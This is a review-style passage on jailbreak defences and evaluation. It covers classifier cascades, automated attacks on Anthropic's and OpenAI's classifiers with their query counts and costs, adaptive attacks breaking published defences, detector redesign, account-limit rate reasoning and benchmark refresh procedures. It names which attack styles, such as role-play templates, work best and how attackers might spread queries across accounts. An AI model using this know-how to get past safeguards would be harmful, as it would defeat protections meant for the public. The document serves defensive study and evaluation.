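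The later paper compares its final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper. But when the older design was rerun for the later paper, it refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came from changes other than the design, such as different thresholds. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it matters here because a paid volunteer with a few dozen free hours is a poor proxy for a generator that can keep trying.

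Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the target model's activations, with external classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. The probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one external classifier also let through fewer attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, so every pair looks somewhat better than it is. Even so, a developer who already has one classifier that reads text would probably gain more from adding a probe than from adding a second such classifier, because the target has to represent the meaning of a disguised request to answer it, and its activations may reveal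 that meaning when the wording hides it.

### The effort it takes to break deployed systems

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and over 7 hours to jailbreak another. AISI attributes part of the increase to added layers of defence, naming extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance across the models in a public competition. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

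Protection also varies by topic within one system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the head of AISI's red team said one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some monitoring models cover only one category of request, and Anthropic trained the classifiers described above on questions about weapons of mass destruction. A generator that accepts any request could therefore face several layers of defence on one topic and little more than safety training on another.

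In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack known to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also worked against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. On biological questions that AISI had not used to develop the attack, answers averaged 68 per cent for technical detail on Anthropic's system and 76 per cent on OpenAI's.

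| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of running the attack | about $330 | about $210 |

The dollar figures leave out most of the effort. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. The attack relied on feedback from the classifiers, so its success does not show that a frozen generator could also succeed.

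AISI found the models' own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers, so nearly all the effort went into the classifiers. This shows a limit of layering. If an attacker can deal with each layer separately, the total effort is roughly the sum of the effort for each layer, and a weak layer adds little to it.

Fixed attacks do much worse against such systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. The classifier stopped most of the fixed ones nearly every time, but the strongest optimised attack usually got through.

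The tests by Timm and colleagues also used fixed attacks, and they estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying combinations at random. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the estimated cost for these models at $14,000 or more. Timm and colleagues recommend screening prompts, answers and the model's reasoning separately, so that one layer can catch what another misses. But they tested each product as a whole, without switching layers on and off, so the difference in cost could come from better layers as easily as from more of them.

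The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol by random search through one set of known techniques, and it doesn't apply to other methods. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

### Counting attempts as a defence

AISI ran its attack from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company had instead blocked half of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 100 blocked prompts, the attacker would have needed about 3,300 accounts, which would probably have cost far more than $330. AISI recommends monitoring for patterns across many interactions, because a classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot detect that it has blocked a thousand similar prompts that day.

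Closing accounts after repeated blocked prompts also works against a frozen generator. If 1 per cent of its prompts get past the filters, it leaves an average of 99 blocked prompts for each success. If a company closes an account at the fifth blocked prompt, the attacker would use up about 20 accounts per success. If the filters share blind spots and 10 per cent of prompts get through, about two accounts would be enough. Correlated failures therefore let more prompts through and leave fewer blocked prompts as evidence.

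Such a strict limit could catch ordinary users who ask about science, because false alarms don't fall at random. If they did, a false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent would put the chance of five or more in 100 prompts at about 1 in 400 million. But Sharma and colleagues found a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could reach the fifth flag in an afternoon. To avoid this, a company would need a higher limit or a person to review each case, and either would give the attacker more tries.

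On a heavily defended subject, combining several different layers of defence with a limit on attempts would probably make most attacks from a frozen generator impractical for a casual user. An organised group with thousands of accounts might still get through. The generator could also remain easy to use on subjects that the extra classifiers do not cover.

### The test nobody has reported

None of the studies discussed here measured a single frozen generator's success as defences were added to the target. Sharma and colleagues came closest, but their prompts were written by people, not by a generator.

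An evaluator could test any combination of filters, under either blocking rule, from one set of records. To collect them, the evaluator would send each of the generator's prompts to the target with the filters switched off, then have every filter score the prompt and the answer, even if another filter had already flagged them. Defences that alter the prompt or change how the model picks its words need a separate run for each combination, because they change the answer.

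The evaluator could also use the records to measure how often both filters miss the same prompts. If 100 out of 1,000 successful prompts get past one filter and 100 get past another, about 10 should get past both if the filters' misses are independent. If 60 do, adding the second filter stops only 40 of the 100 that the first one missed. The evaluator should do this count separately for each subject.

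## What changes when the attacker adapts

Testing a frozen generator against a changed defence favours the defender, because a real attacker can retrain the generator on the new defence. How much worse the defence does against such an attacker depends on how well retraining works and how much time and money it takes.

### Twelve defences against adapted attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, ran the widest test of adapted attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they took 12 published defences, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each one, and tuned it to that defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had let almost nothing through in their developers' own tests.

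Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that draw the model's attention back to the user's instructions, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which changes the model's training, the success rate rose from 2 per cent for static attacks to 96 per cent for adapted ones.

A few defences did somewhat better. PIGuard, a separate classifier, held the attack's success rate to 71 per cent. MELON, which runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares the results, held it to 76 per cent when the attacker did not know how the defence worked and 95 per cent when the attacker did. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 points, but that benefit would last only until someone published the design.

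These results are good evidence that static tests overstate robustness. They are weaker evidence about jailbreak generators, partly because only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two adaptive jailbreak attacks got past both a Meta classifier and a defence that looks up stored safety rules.

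Nasr and colleagues also chose between several kinds of attack rather than using one trained generator throughout. People still did better than the automated attacks. In a contest with over 500 participants, every challenge was beaten by at least one person, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selected subset.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and said they were not studying how hard any defence was to break, so their paper does not show that the defences were easy to break. Their attacks on the classifiers also used each classifier's confidence score, which a company does not have to reveal.

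Adapting attacks to RPO may have made little difference. Two adapted attacks succeeded on 96 and 98 per cent of requests, but ArrAttack had already succeeded on 95 per cent against RPO on Guanaco without training on that defence. The tests used different requests and judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but RPO looks weak against both adapted and unadapted attacks.

### Old and new generators on the same targets

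*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It introduces a generator called IHO and compares it with older attacks, including AmpleGCG. The researchers trained IHO separately on each target, and also ran GCG, the search behind AmpleGCG, afresh on each one. The table gives success rates on 40 requests not used to train IHO, with 512 tries per request.

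| Target | AmpleGCG, frozen | GCG, run afresh | IHO, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a separate classifier | 0% | not possible | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers and a separate classifier | 0% | not possible | 57% |

On Llama 3, AmpleGCG failed on all 40 of these requests and succeeded on only 1 of another 60, compared with its original 99 per cent success rate on Llama-2. A stricter judge could explain part of the drop, but GCG, the method behind AmpleGCG, still succeeded on more than half of the 100 requests under the same judge. The frozen generator therefore failed to carry over to Llama 3 even though the method behind it still worked. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests,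 GCG failed too, and only a new method succeeded.

Extra defences still helped against the refitted generator. Adding a classifier cut IHO's success rate by 32 percentage points on Qwen and by 15 on Llama with Circuit Breakers, even though IHO had trained against the combination. The true rates are probably lower than the table shows, since IHO trained on verdicts from the same judge that scored it. When one of the researchers checked a sample of the answers by hand, the estimated success rates fell, especially with Circuit Breakers, but IHO still succeeded clearly more often than its untrained version.

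The researchers also tested frozen generators on new targets. The generators did well when the new target was about as hard to jailbreak as the one they were trained on. A generator trained on a weakly protected model did badly against a strongly protected one, and one trained on a strongly protected model lost some of its effect on weakly protected ones. A frozen generator should therefore cope better with a modest update than with one that makes its target much harder to jailbreak.

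Refitting doesn't always help, though. A generator trained on a Qwen model succeeded on 37 of 40 requests against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with its own content filter, while one trained on GLM itself succeeded on 34. The difference could be chance. The researchers suspect the Qwen generator learned more because its easier target gave it more successes to learn from. If so, an attacker might do better by training on a weak open model than by refitting against a strong commercial one.

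An attacker who practises on a different model is also less likely to be noticed. The researchers had considered testing OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had been granted access for this kind of research.

### When adaptation fails

Some defences still work against an attacker trained specifically to beat them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. BCT trains the model to give the same answer to both, while ACT trains it to have the same internal activations just before it starts to answer.

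ACT and BCT both reduced the success of fixed jailbreaks on five models. Shah and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each defended model. This attacker succeeded nearly every time on undefended models. Its success rate against ACT was close to zero on three of the five models, but BCT was a much less reliable defence.

In a separate test of prompt injection, a developer who relied on a fixed set of attacks would have chosen the wrong defence. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, one fixed set succeeded 4 per cent of the time against BCT and 30 per cent against ACT. Adapted attacks, on a different benchmark, succeeded 57 per cent of the time against BCT and 37 per cent against ACT.

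ACT's good results depend on the strength of the attacker. An attacker that always beats an undefended model may still be too weak to find the gaps in a defended one. Shah and colleagues designed both the attacker and the defence. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither defence stopped adapted prompt injections.

A guard can also protect better against some risks than others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. After attackers had three rounds to adapt to the guard, it still cut their success rate on privacy risks from 43 to 8 per cent. For attacks that tamper with a task's description, it cut the rate only from 53 to 43 per cent.

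### How JBShield was rebuilt

JBShield is a defence that flags a prompt only if it finds two warning signals in a model's internal activations. Its developers had reported a success rate of zero for some attacks. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack for this rule that beat both JBShield and the model, Llama 3 8B, on 47 of 100 requests. They then recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt and reran the attack on each version. It still succeeded on between 38 and 59 requests because recalibration didn't change the decision rule.

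They therefore replaced the rule. Their new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), works as follows:

1. At three layers of the model, the defender subtracts the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction", which earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses.
2. For each new prompt, RTV measures how closely the activations line up with that direction at each of the three layers, for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint.
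3. RTV compares the fingerprint with those of ordinary harmless prompts and of plainly harmful ones.
4. If the fingerprint is far from both groups, RTV flags the prompt.

The distance from a group is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the fingerprint, μ is the group's average fingerprint, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how far they move together. A deviation counts for more if that number rarely varies within the group. RTV uses the smaller of the two distances as its score. A plainly harmful prompt can therefore pass, but the model should refuse it anyway.

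Setting up RTV requires no examples of jailbreaks, unlike retraining a classifier on a new attack. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar tested from their attack on JBShield. With the rate at 1 per cent, it caught 133. A service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them at the 5 per cent rate and 10,000 at the 1 per cent rate.

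Derya and Sunar then attacked their own repair with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and, by their count, took 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. The computation per success rose by much more than that, because most attempts failed. They stopped each attempt after 600 steps, so longer attempts might succeed more often, although most of the successful ones finished well before the limit.

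The 7 per cent figure applies to one family of attacks, which add an optimised string to the request, but an attacker could switch to another family. RTV missed 42 per cent of prompts from PAIR and 28 per cent from AutoDAN, though neither attack had been adapted to it. The old JBShield missed 23 and 3 per cent. Some of the missed prompts may have failed against the model itself. PAIR writes fluent prose, as ArrAttack does, and Derya and Sunar think such prompts look too much like harmless ones inside the model. RTV therefore improved on JBShield against the attack that had broken it, but did worse against some others. It has also been tested against only one round of adaptation, on one model.

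### Updating faster than the attacker can refit

Even when refitting works, it takes time, and the defence may change again before the attacker has finished. As an illustration, suppose that a developer changes the defence every D days and that each change completely disables the attacker's generator. The attacker starts refitting at once and needs A days. The generator then works for a share of the time equal to

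(D − A) / D,

or never, if A is greater than D.

With weekly updates, like the detector retraining that Piet and colleagues tested, D is 7. An attacker who needs 2 days has a working generator for 5 days out of 7, or 71 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs 10 days never has a working generator, because the defence changes before it is ready. Faster updates help most when D is close to A. For the attacker who needs 2 days, switching from fortnightly to weekly updates reduces the working time from 86 to 71 per cent, while switching from weekly updates to one every three days reduces it to 33 per cent.

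D should measure the time between updates that affect the generator, since Ming and colleagues found that updates for other threats did little against a new style of attack. If only one weekly update in six disables the generator, D is 42 days. The attacker who needs 2 days then has a working generator 95 per cent of the time, and the one who needs 10 days has one 76 per cent of the time.

An attacker may also refit faster with practice. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other over 24 rounds. In the later rounds, attacks that resembled a recent success were more likely to work than others, by 12 percentage points while the defender stayed the same and by 11 points after it had changed. The attacker could therefore build on past successes after each update, though a complete redesign of the defence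 might leave less to reuse.

The model omits partial success. If a refitted generator succeeds on 90 per cent of requests and an outdated one on 30 per cent, an attacker who needs 2 days to refit after each weekly update averages 73 per cent. The attacker who needs 10 days can also still succeed on some requests by using an outdated generator.

It also leaves out limits on attempts, which can slow refitting. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. At 50,000 queries a day per account, an attacker with one account would need about 13 days for the queries alone, which is too long if the defence changes weekly. Using several accounts would shorten that time.

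If the company notices the attacker's queries, it can lengthen A by closing the accounts and shorten D by training on the prompts. The attacker can avoid this risk by refitting the generator to an open model on their own hardware, but the result may not work against the company's defences.

The share of time that the generator works matters most for misuse that needs a steady supply of answers. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer can wait until the generator works again, so a system that is safe six days a week offers little protection against them.

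### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that a developer cannot avoid this race by building a defence that never needs updating, because some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026.

The proof adapts a result that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, in a later version by Gregory Chaitin. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then has three steps:

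1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement that no program of n bits or fewer can print a given forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs that short, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
2. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through every prompt and every possible proof until it found a verified case, and print that prompt.
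3. This search program would itself be short. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, it only has to contain the number n, and writing down a million, for example, takes just 20 bits. For a large enough n, a program shorter than n bits would therefore print a prompt that no such program can print, which is a contradiction.

So the checker can never verify certain true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test in full.

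Whether this result applies to jailbreaks is open to question. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A system that refuses every request also has a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt gets past it. The conclusion therefore requires at least that the system remain useful, and the proof does not show where it uses that condition. The claim that any useful system has some jailbreak is still easy to believe, because the UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested.

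Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that a jailbreak exists, not how much it would cost to find. The Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about a twentieth of a cent per query. At that price, if one random try in 10,000 succeeded, a jailbreak would cost $5 on average. If one in 10 billion succeeded, it would cost $5 million. Vassilev's conclusion holds in both cases, but an ordinary criminal could afford only the first attack. The proof also doesn't imply that a frozen generator will keep working, since the prompt that gets past the next version of a defence may be one the generator would never write.

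Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and that a new rule may block prompts that worked before. He therefore recommends constant monitoring and updating. In a June 2026 statement, NIST describes three parts to this: testers who keep looking for new jailbreaks, updates that block what they find, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have.

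That aim is more realistic than perfect security, but defenders have to set the price with a particular attacker in mind. A cost of $14,000 would deter most curious people but very few governments. Recovery also works better for some harms than for others. A company can close the account of someone using its model to run a fraud, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has read them.

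## How safety evaluations should be refreshed

When defences change every few weeks, the tests need to change too. An unchanged jailbreak test can lose its value. Developers may train on its prompts, which improves a model's score more than its safety. The attacks may also stop working on newer models, so that every model passes and the test no longer shows which ones are safer.

### Old attacks and new defences

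*TERM* tested its defence in November 2026 against seven attacks, all from papers published in 2023 or 2024. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 38 per cent of the attack prompts failed without the defence and 97 per cent failed with it. On the newer Qwen3.5 9B, 94.6 per cent already failed without the defence and 95.6 per cent failed with it. Even a perfect defence could have added only 5.4 points there, so a good defence and a mediocre one could have scored nearly the same.

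Only 43 per cent of the same attacks failed against Gemma 3 4B without the defence, so a set of attacks can be out of date for one model but still useful for testing another. The developers left testing against attacks adapted to their defence for future work, although such attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined.

Evaluators sometimes retire a test. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking of models on 1,000 human-written prompts, has been labelled "deprecated" since January 2025.

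### Few benchmarks are built to last

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 popular benchmarks, some of them about safety. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, assigns each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and initially treats it as certain to occur. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce a problem's severity or likelihood.

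For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8. If the benchmark's owners refuse to run it on demand, the likelihood falls by 70 per cent, and the benchmark earns

0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points.

McGregor and colleagues add up the points and convert them to a scale on which 100 means a benchmark has removed all the known risk. On longevity, 20 of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less, including six that scored zero. Only two scored above 50. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark, scored 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. The public version scored 9.

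Secrecy explains most of the difference. Academics usually publish their test data so that others can repeat the experiment, which lets developers train on it. A public judge causes a similar problem, because a developer can run it on the model's answers and block whatever it flags. The model then gets a perfect score, but users still receive every harmful answer that the judge misses.

These scores reflect the precautions a benchmark takes and don't measure how long it stays useful. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models had mastered seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI, but they call the sample far too small for conclusions. The severities and likelihoods are expert estimates, and when five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately. At least one of them also worked on AILuminate, which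 scored highest.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, released its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems, three of them small enough to count as "accessible" and five larger. They sent each system 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first in plain form and then reworded by known jailbreak attacks. The same judge scored both sets of answers. The main result is the resilience gap:

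resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

The requests came from about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts. The researchers kept those that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely, favouring prompts that most systems had handled safely. Two people then chose the final 24 in each category. The researchers implemented 12 attacks but omitted one from the results because of a problem with the judge.

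Across all systems and the other 11 attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

| Category | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | 11.6 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.3% | 16.9% | 9.6 |
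| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 |
| Defamation | 11.5% | 19.7% | 8.3 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.9 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.1% | 16.1% | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |

The gap was widest for violent crimes and weapons, the categories the systems had refused most reliably. On plain requests about violent crime, the eight systems gave 3 unsafe answers out of 192. A jailbreak has more refusals to turn into unsafe answers in such a category, so a good result on plain requests is weak evidence of how the systems will respond under attack.

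The rate of unsafe answers also depended on the type of attack. It was 35.7 per cent for role-play and template attacks and 32.8 per cent for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording had rates between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent, barely higher than the plain requests.

The gap averaged 7.57 points across all eight systems but about 21 points for the three accessible ones, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The difference between the groups is fragile because there are only eight systems. Gemma 4 31B is on the boundary, and counting it as accessible would have lowered that group's average to below 16 points.

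Maple and colleagues cannot tell why some gaps were negative. The systems may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused, or they may have failed to understand the disguised request. The judge may also have failed to decode a disguised answer. The attacks' age may also have contributed, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best on three models, all older than the larger systems tested.

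A system that recognises the style might also refuse harmless requests written in it, and this benchmark does not measure those refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one to test for them.

### What the judge's errors do to the gap

When the researchers compared the judge with human labels, it missed 16.4 per cent of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. These cannot be its error rates on the whole benchmark. A judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9 per cent of answers even if the system were perfectly safe, but it flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack. Applying Chouldechova and colleagues' correction with the published error rates gives a true rate of −42 per cent, which is impossible.

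The human-labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most. They came from only 15 requests, and a single person labelled all but 40 of the 859. To correct the headline figures, MLCommons would need people to label two random samples of the benchmark's own answers, one for plain requests and one for attacks.

The separate samples matter because the judge could create a gap by itself. Suppose that 10 per cent of answers were truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge flagged all of them. If it also flagged 1.2 per cent of safe answers to plain requests and 9.6 per cent of safe answers to attacks, it would report 11.1 and 18.6 per cent. These figures almost exactly match the published result, even though the attacks in this example had no effect. The example is extreme, but the published error rates cannot rule it out.

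Readers also need the two rates behind each gap. If one system's unsafe answers rise from 1 to 15 per cent and another's rise from 10 to 20 per cent, the gaps are 14 and 10 points. The first system is safer in both conditions despite its larger gap. Training on the public AILuminate prompts could widen a system's gap by teaching it to refuse the plain requests but not the disguised ones.

An earlier version of the benchmark, dated October 2025, found a gap of 19.8 points for text systems. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 7.57 as a year of progress. MLCommons had changed the systems, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions. They could have said something about the trend if they had rerun even part of the old test.

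### Generating new prompts automatically

Replacing old prompts need not take much human work. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a way to build a new test set from existing attacks:

1. The evaluator runs several published attack methods on a few small open models, using a fixed list of harmful requests. This produces a large pool of prompts.
2. The evaluator tries the prompts on all of those models and selects the ones that succeed on the most.
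3. Every other model then receives the same selected prompts, so that the comparison between models is fair.

The researchers used 200 requests and four small models to select 500 prompts. These prompts succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time on average against ten models not used in the selection, compared with 53.1 per cent for 500 prompts drawn at random from the pool.

Strong prompts do not necessarily make the best test, because models look alike if nearly all of them fail. The selected prompts clearly distinguished 71 per cent of model pairs, while the random ones distinguished 87 per cent. The selection also left out over a fifth of the original requests. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the best prompts for each request, they covered every request and distinguished 84 per cent of the pairs, with a success rate of 73.3 per cent.

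They then rebuilt the test without any of its original prompts. The two versions ranked the ten models similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, which means about 4 of the 45 pairs of models swapped order. An evaluator can therefore replace the prompts and keep most of the ranking. The success rates may shift, so it would be wise to run the old and new prompts once on the same models before retiring the old ones.

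This method changes the wording of the prompts but keeps the attack methods. A developer who has only memorised the old prompts will do worse on the new ones, but one who has trained a defence on that style of attack may still do well. Ming and colleagues found that such training also worked against new prompts in the same style. The evaluator therefore also has to add new attack methods from time to time, which Zhang and colleagues found made the test more effective.

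A low score on such a test can also be misleading. A version of Llama 3 8B hardened with Circuit Breakers gave violating answers to only 7 per cent of the selected prompts. But IHO, the generator trained against the same type of defence, succeeded on most of its requests, though it had many more tries at each. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method does not replace a search for new attacks.

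### A refresh procedure

Prompts have to stay the same if results from different dates are to be comparable, but they have to change if developers are not to train on them. One set cannot do both, so an evaluation needs several parts:

1. **A fixed core.** The evaluator sends the same requests and attack prompts in every round and uses the same judge. Because developers may eventually train on these prompts, a good score proves little, but a worse score than last time is a warning.
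2. **A rotating private set.** The evaluator draws unused prompts from a secret reserve for each round and retires them afterwards.
3. **Regression tests.** These are attacks that once worked, including any that the developer claims to have fixed. The evaluator reruns them to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness.
4. **An adaptive test.** Human experts or a refitted generator attack the current system within a stated budget.

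Evaluators should normally use prompts from the private set only once on a commercial system, because the company receives a copy of every prompt they send. MLCommons left such systems out of its first release partly to keep control of its prompts. That protected the test but excluded many of the most widely used models.

Comparing a model's results on public and private prompts can reveal whether it was trained on the test. Scale AI published 500 of the 1,010 prompts in *Fortress*. If the two groups were equally hard and a new model does much better on the public prompts, its training data probably included them.

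The budget for the adaptive test should cover the hours of expert work, the number of queries and how much of the defence the attacker can see. At least one public tracker already states the number of tries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives prompt-injection results from the security company Gray Swan, whose testers got past the best model 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and the worst model 94.3 per cent of the time.

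Four kinds of event should lead to a new round:

| Event | What to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All four parts | An update can fix one weakness and reopen another |
| Changed defence or system prompt | Core, regression tests and adaptive test | Old attacks cannot show how easily an attacker could adapt |
| New class of attack | The new attack on all current systems, then add it to the regression tests | The existing prompts do not cover it |
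| Set period with no known change | Core, private set and regression tests | A company can change a hosted system without telling anyone |

The time between scheduled tests determines how long an unannounced change can go unnoticed. If such changes happen at random times, the average delay is half that interval, or about two weeks with monthly tests. The automated parts of the evaluation are cheap enough to run monthly, since even the UK AI Security Institute's long automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost only a few hundred dollars to run. The adaptive test needs expert time, which is much more expensive, so it makes sense to save that test for new models and substantial changes to the defences.

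### Where a frozen generator fits

A frozen generator works well as a regression test because it produces new prompts in every round but does not change, which keeps the test's difficulty roughly constant. If its success rate rises after an update, the update has probably weakened the model's defences. Testing with AmpleGCG would have shown such a rise for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5.

A fall in a generator's success rate is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' retrained defender blocked its attacker on nearly every request, but the attacker still succeeded against another hardened model more than half the time. An evaluator who passes a generator's prompts to the developer may see the same drop, and will then need a different generator to test whether the system is safer in general.

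Even an attack success rate of zero does not show that the system would resist a refitted generator or one that writes in another style. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) likewise says that a model that fails FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards can be broken with publicly documented techniques, but that passing does not make a model secure.

### How many requests each round needs

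A round without a single violation still leaves room for doubt. The 95 per cent upper bound is the violation rate p at which a clean round of n independent requests would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test finds no violations in 24 requests, the number MLCommons used in each category, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 11.7 per cent. If it finds none in all 264 requests, the bound is 1.1 per cent. If the judge misses 16.4 per cent of violations, the bounds rise to about 14 and 1.3 per cent. These bounds apply only to similar requests under the same attacks.

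The same calculation applies to adaptive tests. If ten independent teams each spend the full budget and all fail, the chance that another such team would succeed could be as high as 26 per cent.

Detecting a change between two rounds takes more requests. Suppose that an evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With different requests in each round, the number needed per round is about

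n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two rounds.

| Change in the rate of violating answers | Requests needed per round |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |

With 264 requests per round, an evaluator would detect a rise in the rate from 5 to 10 per cent only about 59 per cent of the time. With 24 requests, the chance is roughly one in ten, so the rate for a single category of the MLCommons benchmark could double on one system and probably go undetected.

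The fixed core needs fewer requests because it reuses them, so each answer can be compared with the earlier answer to the same request. If 6 per cent of requests newly get a violating answer and 1 per cent stop getting one, about 220 requests are enough to detect the change. The private set needs the full 430 because its prompts are new each time. AILuminate has roughly 12,000 private prompts in each language, enough for 27 such rounds, or nearly seven years of quarterly tests.

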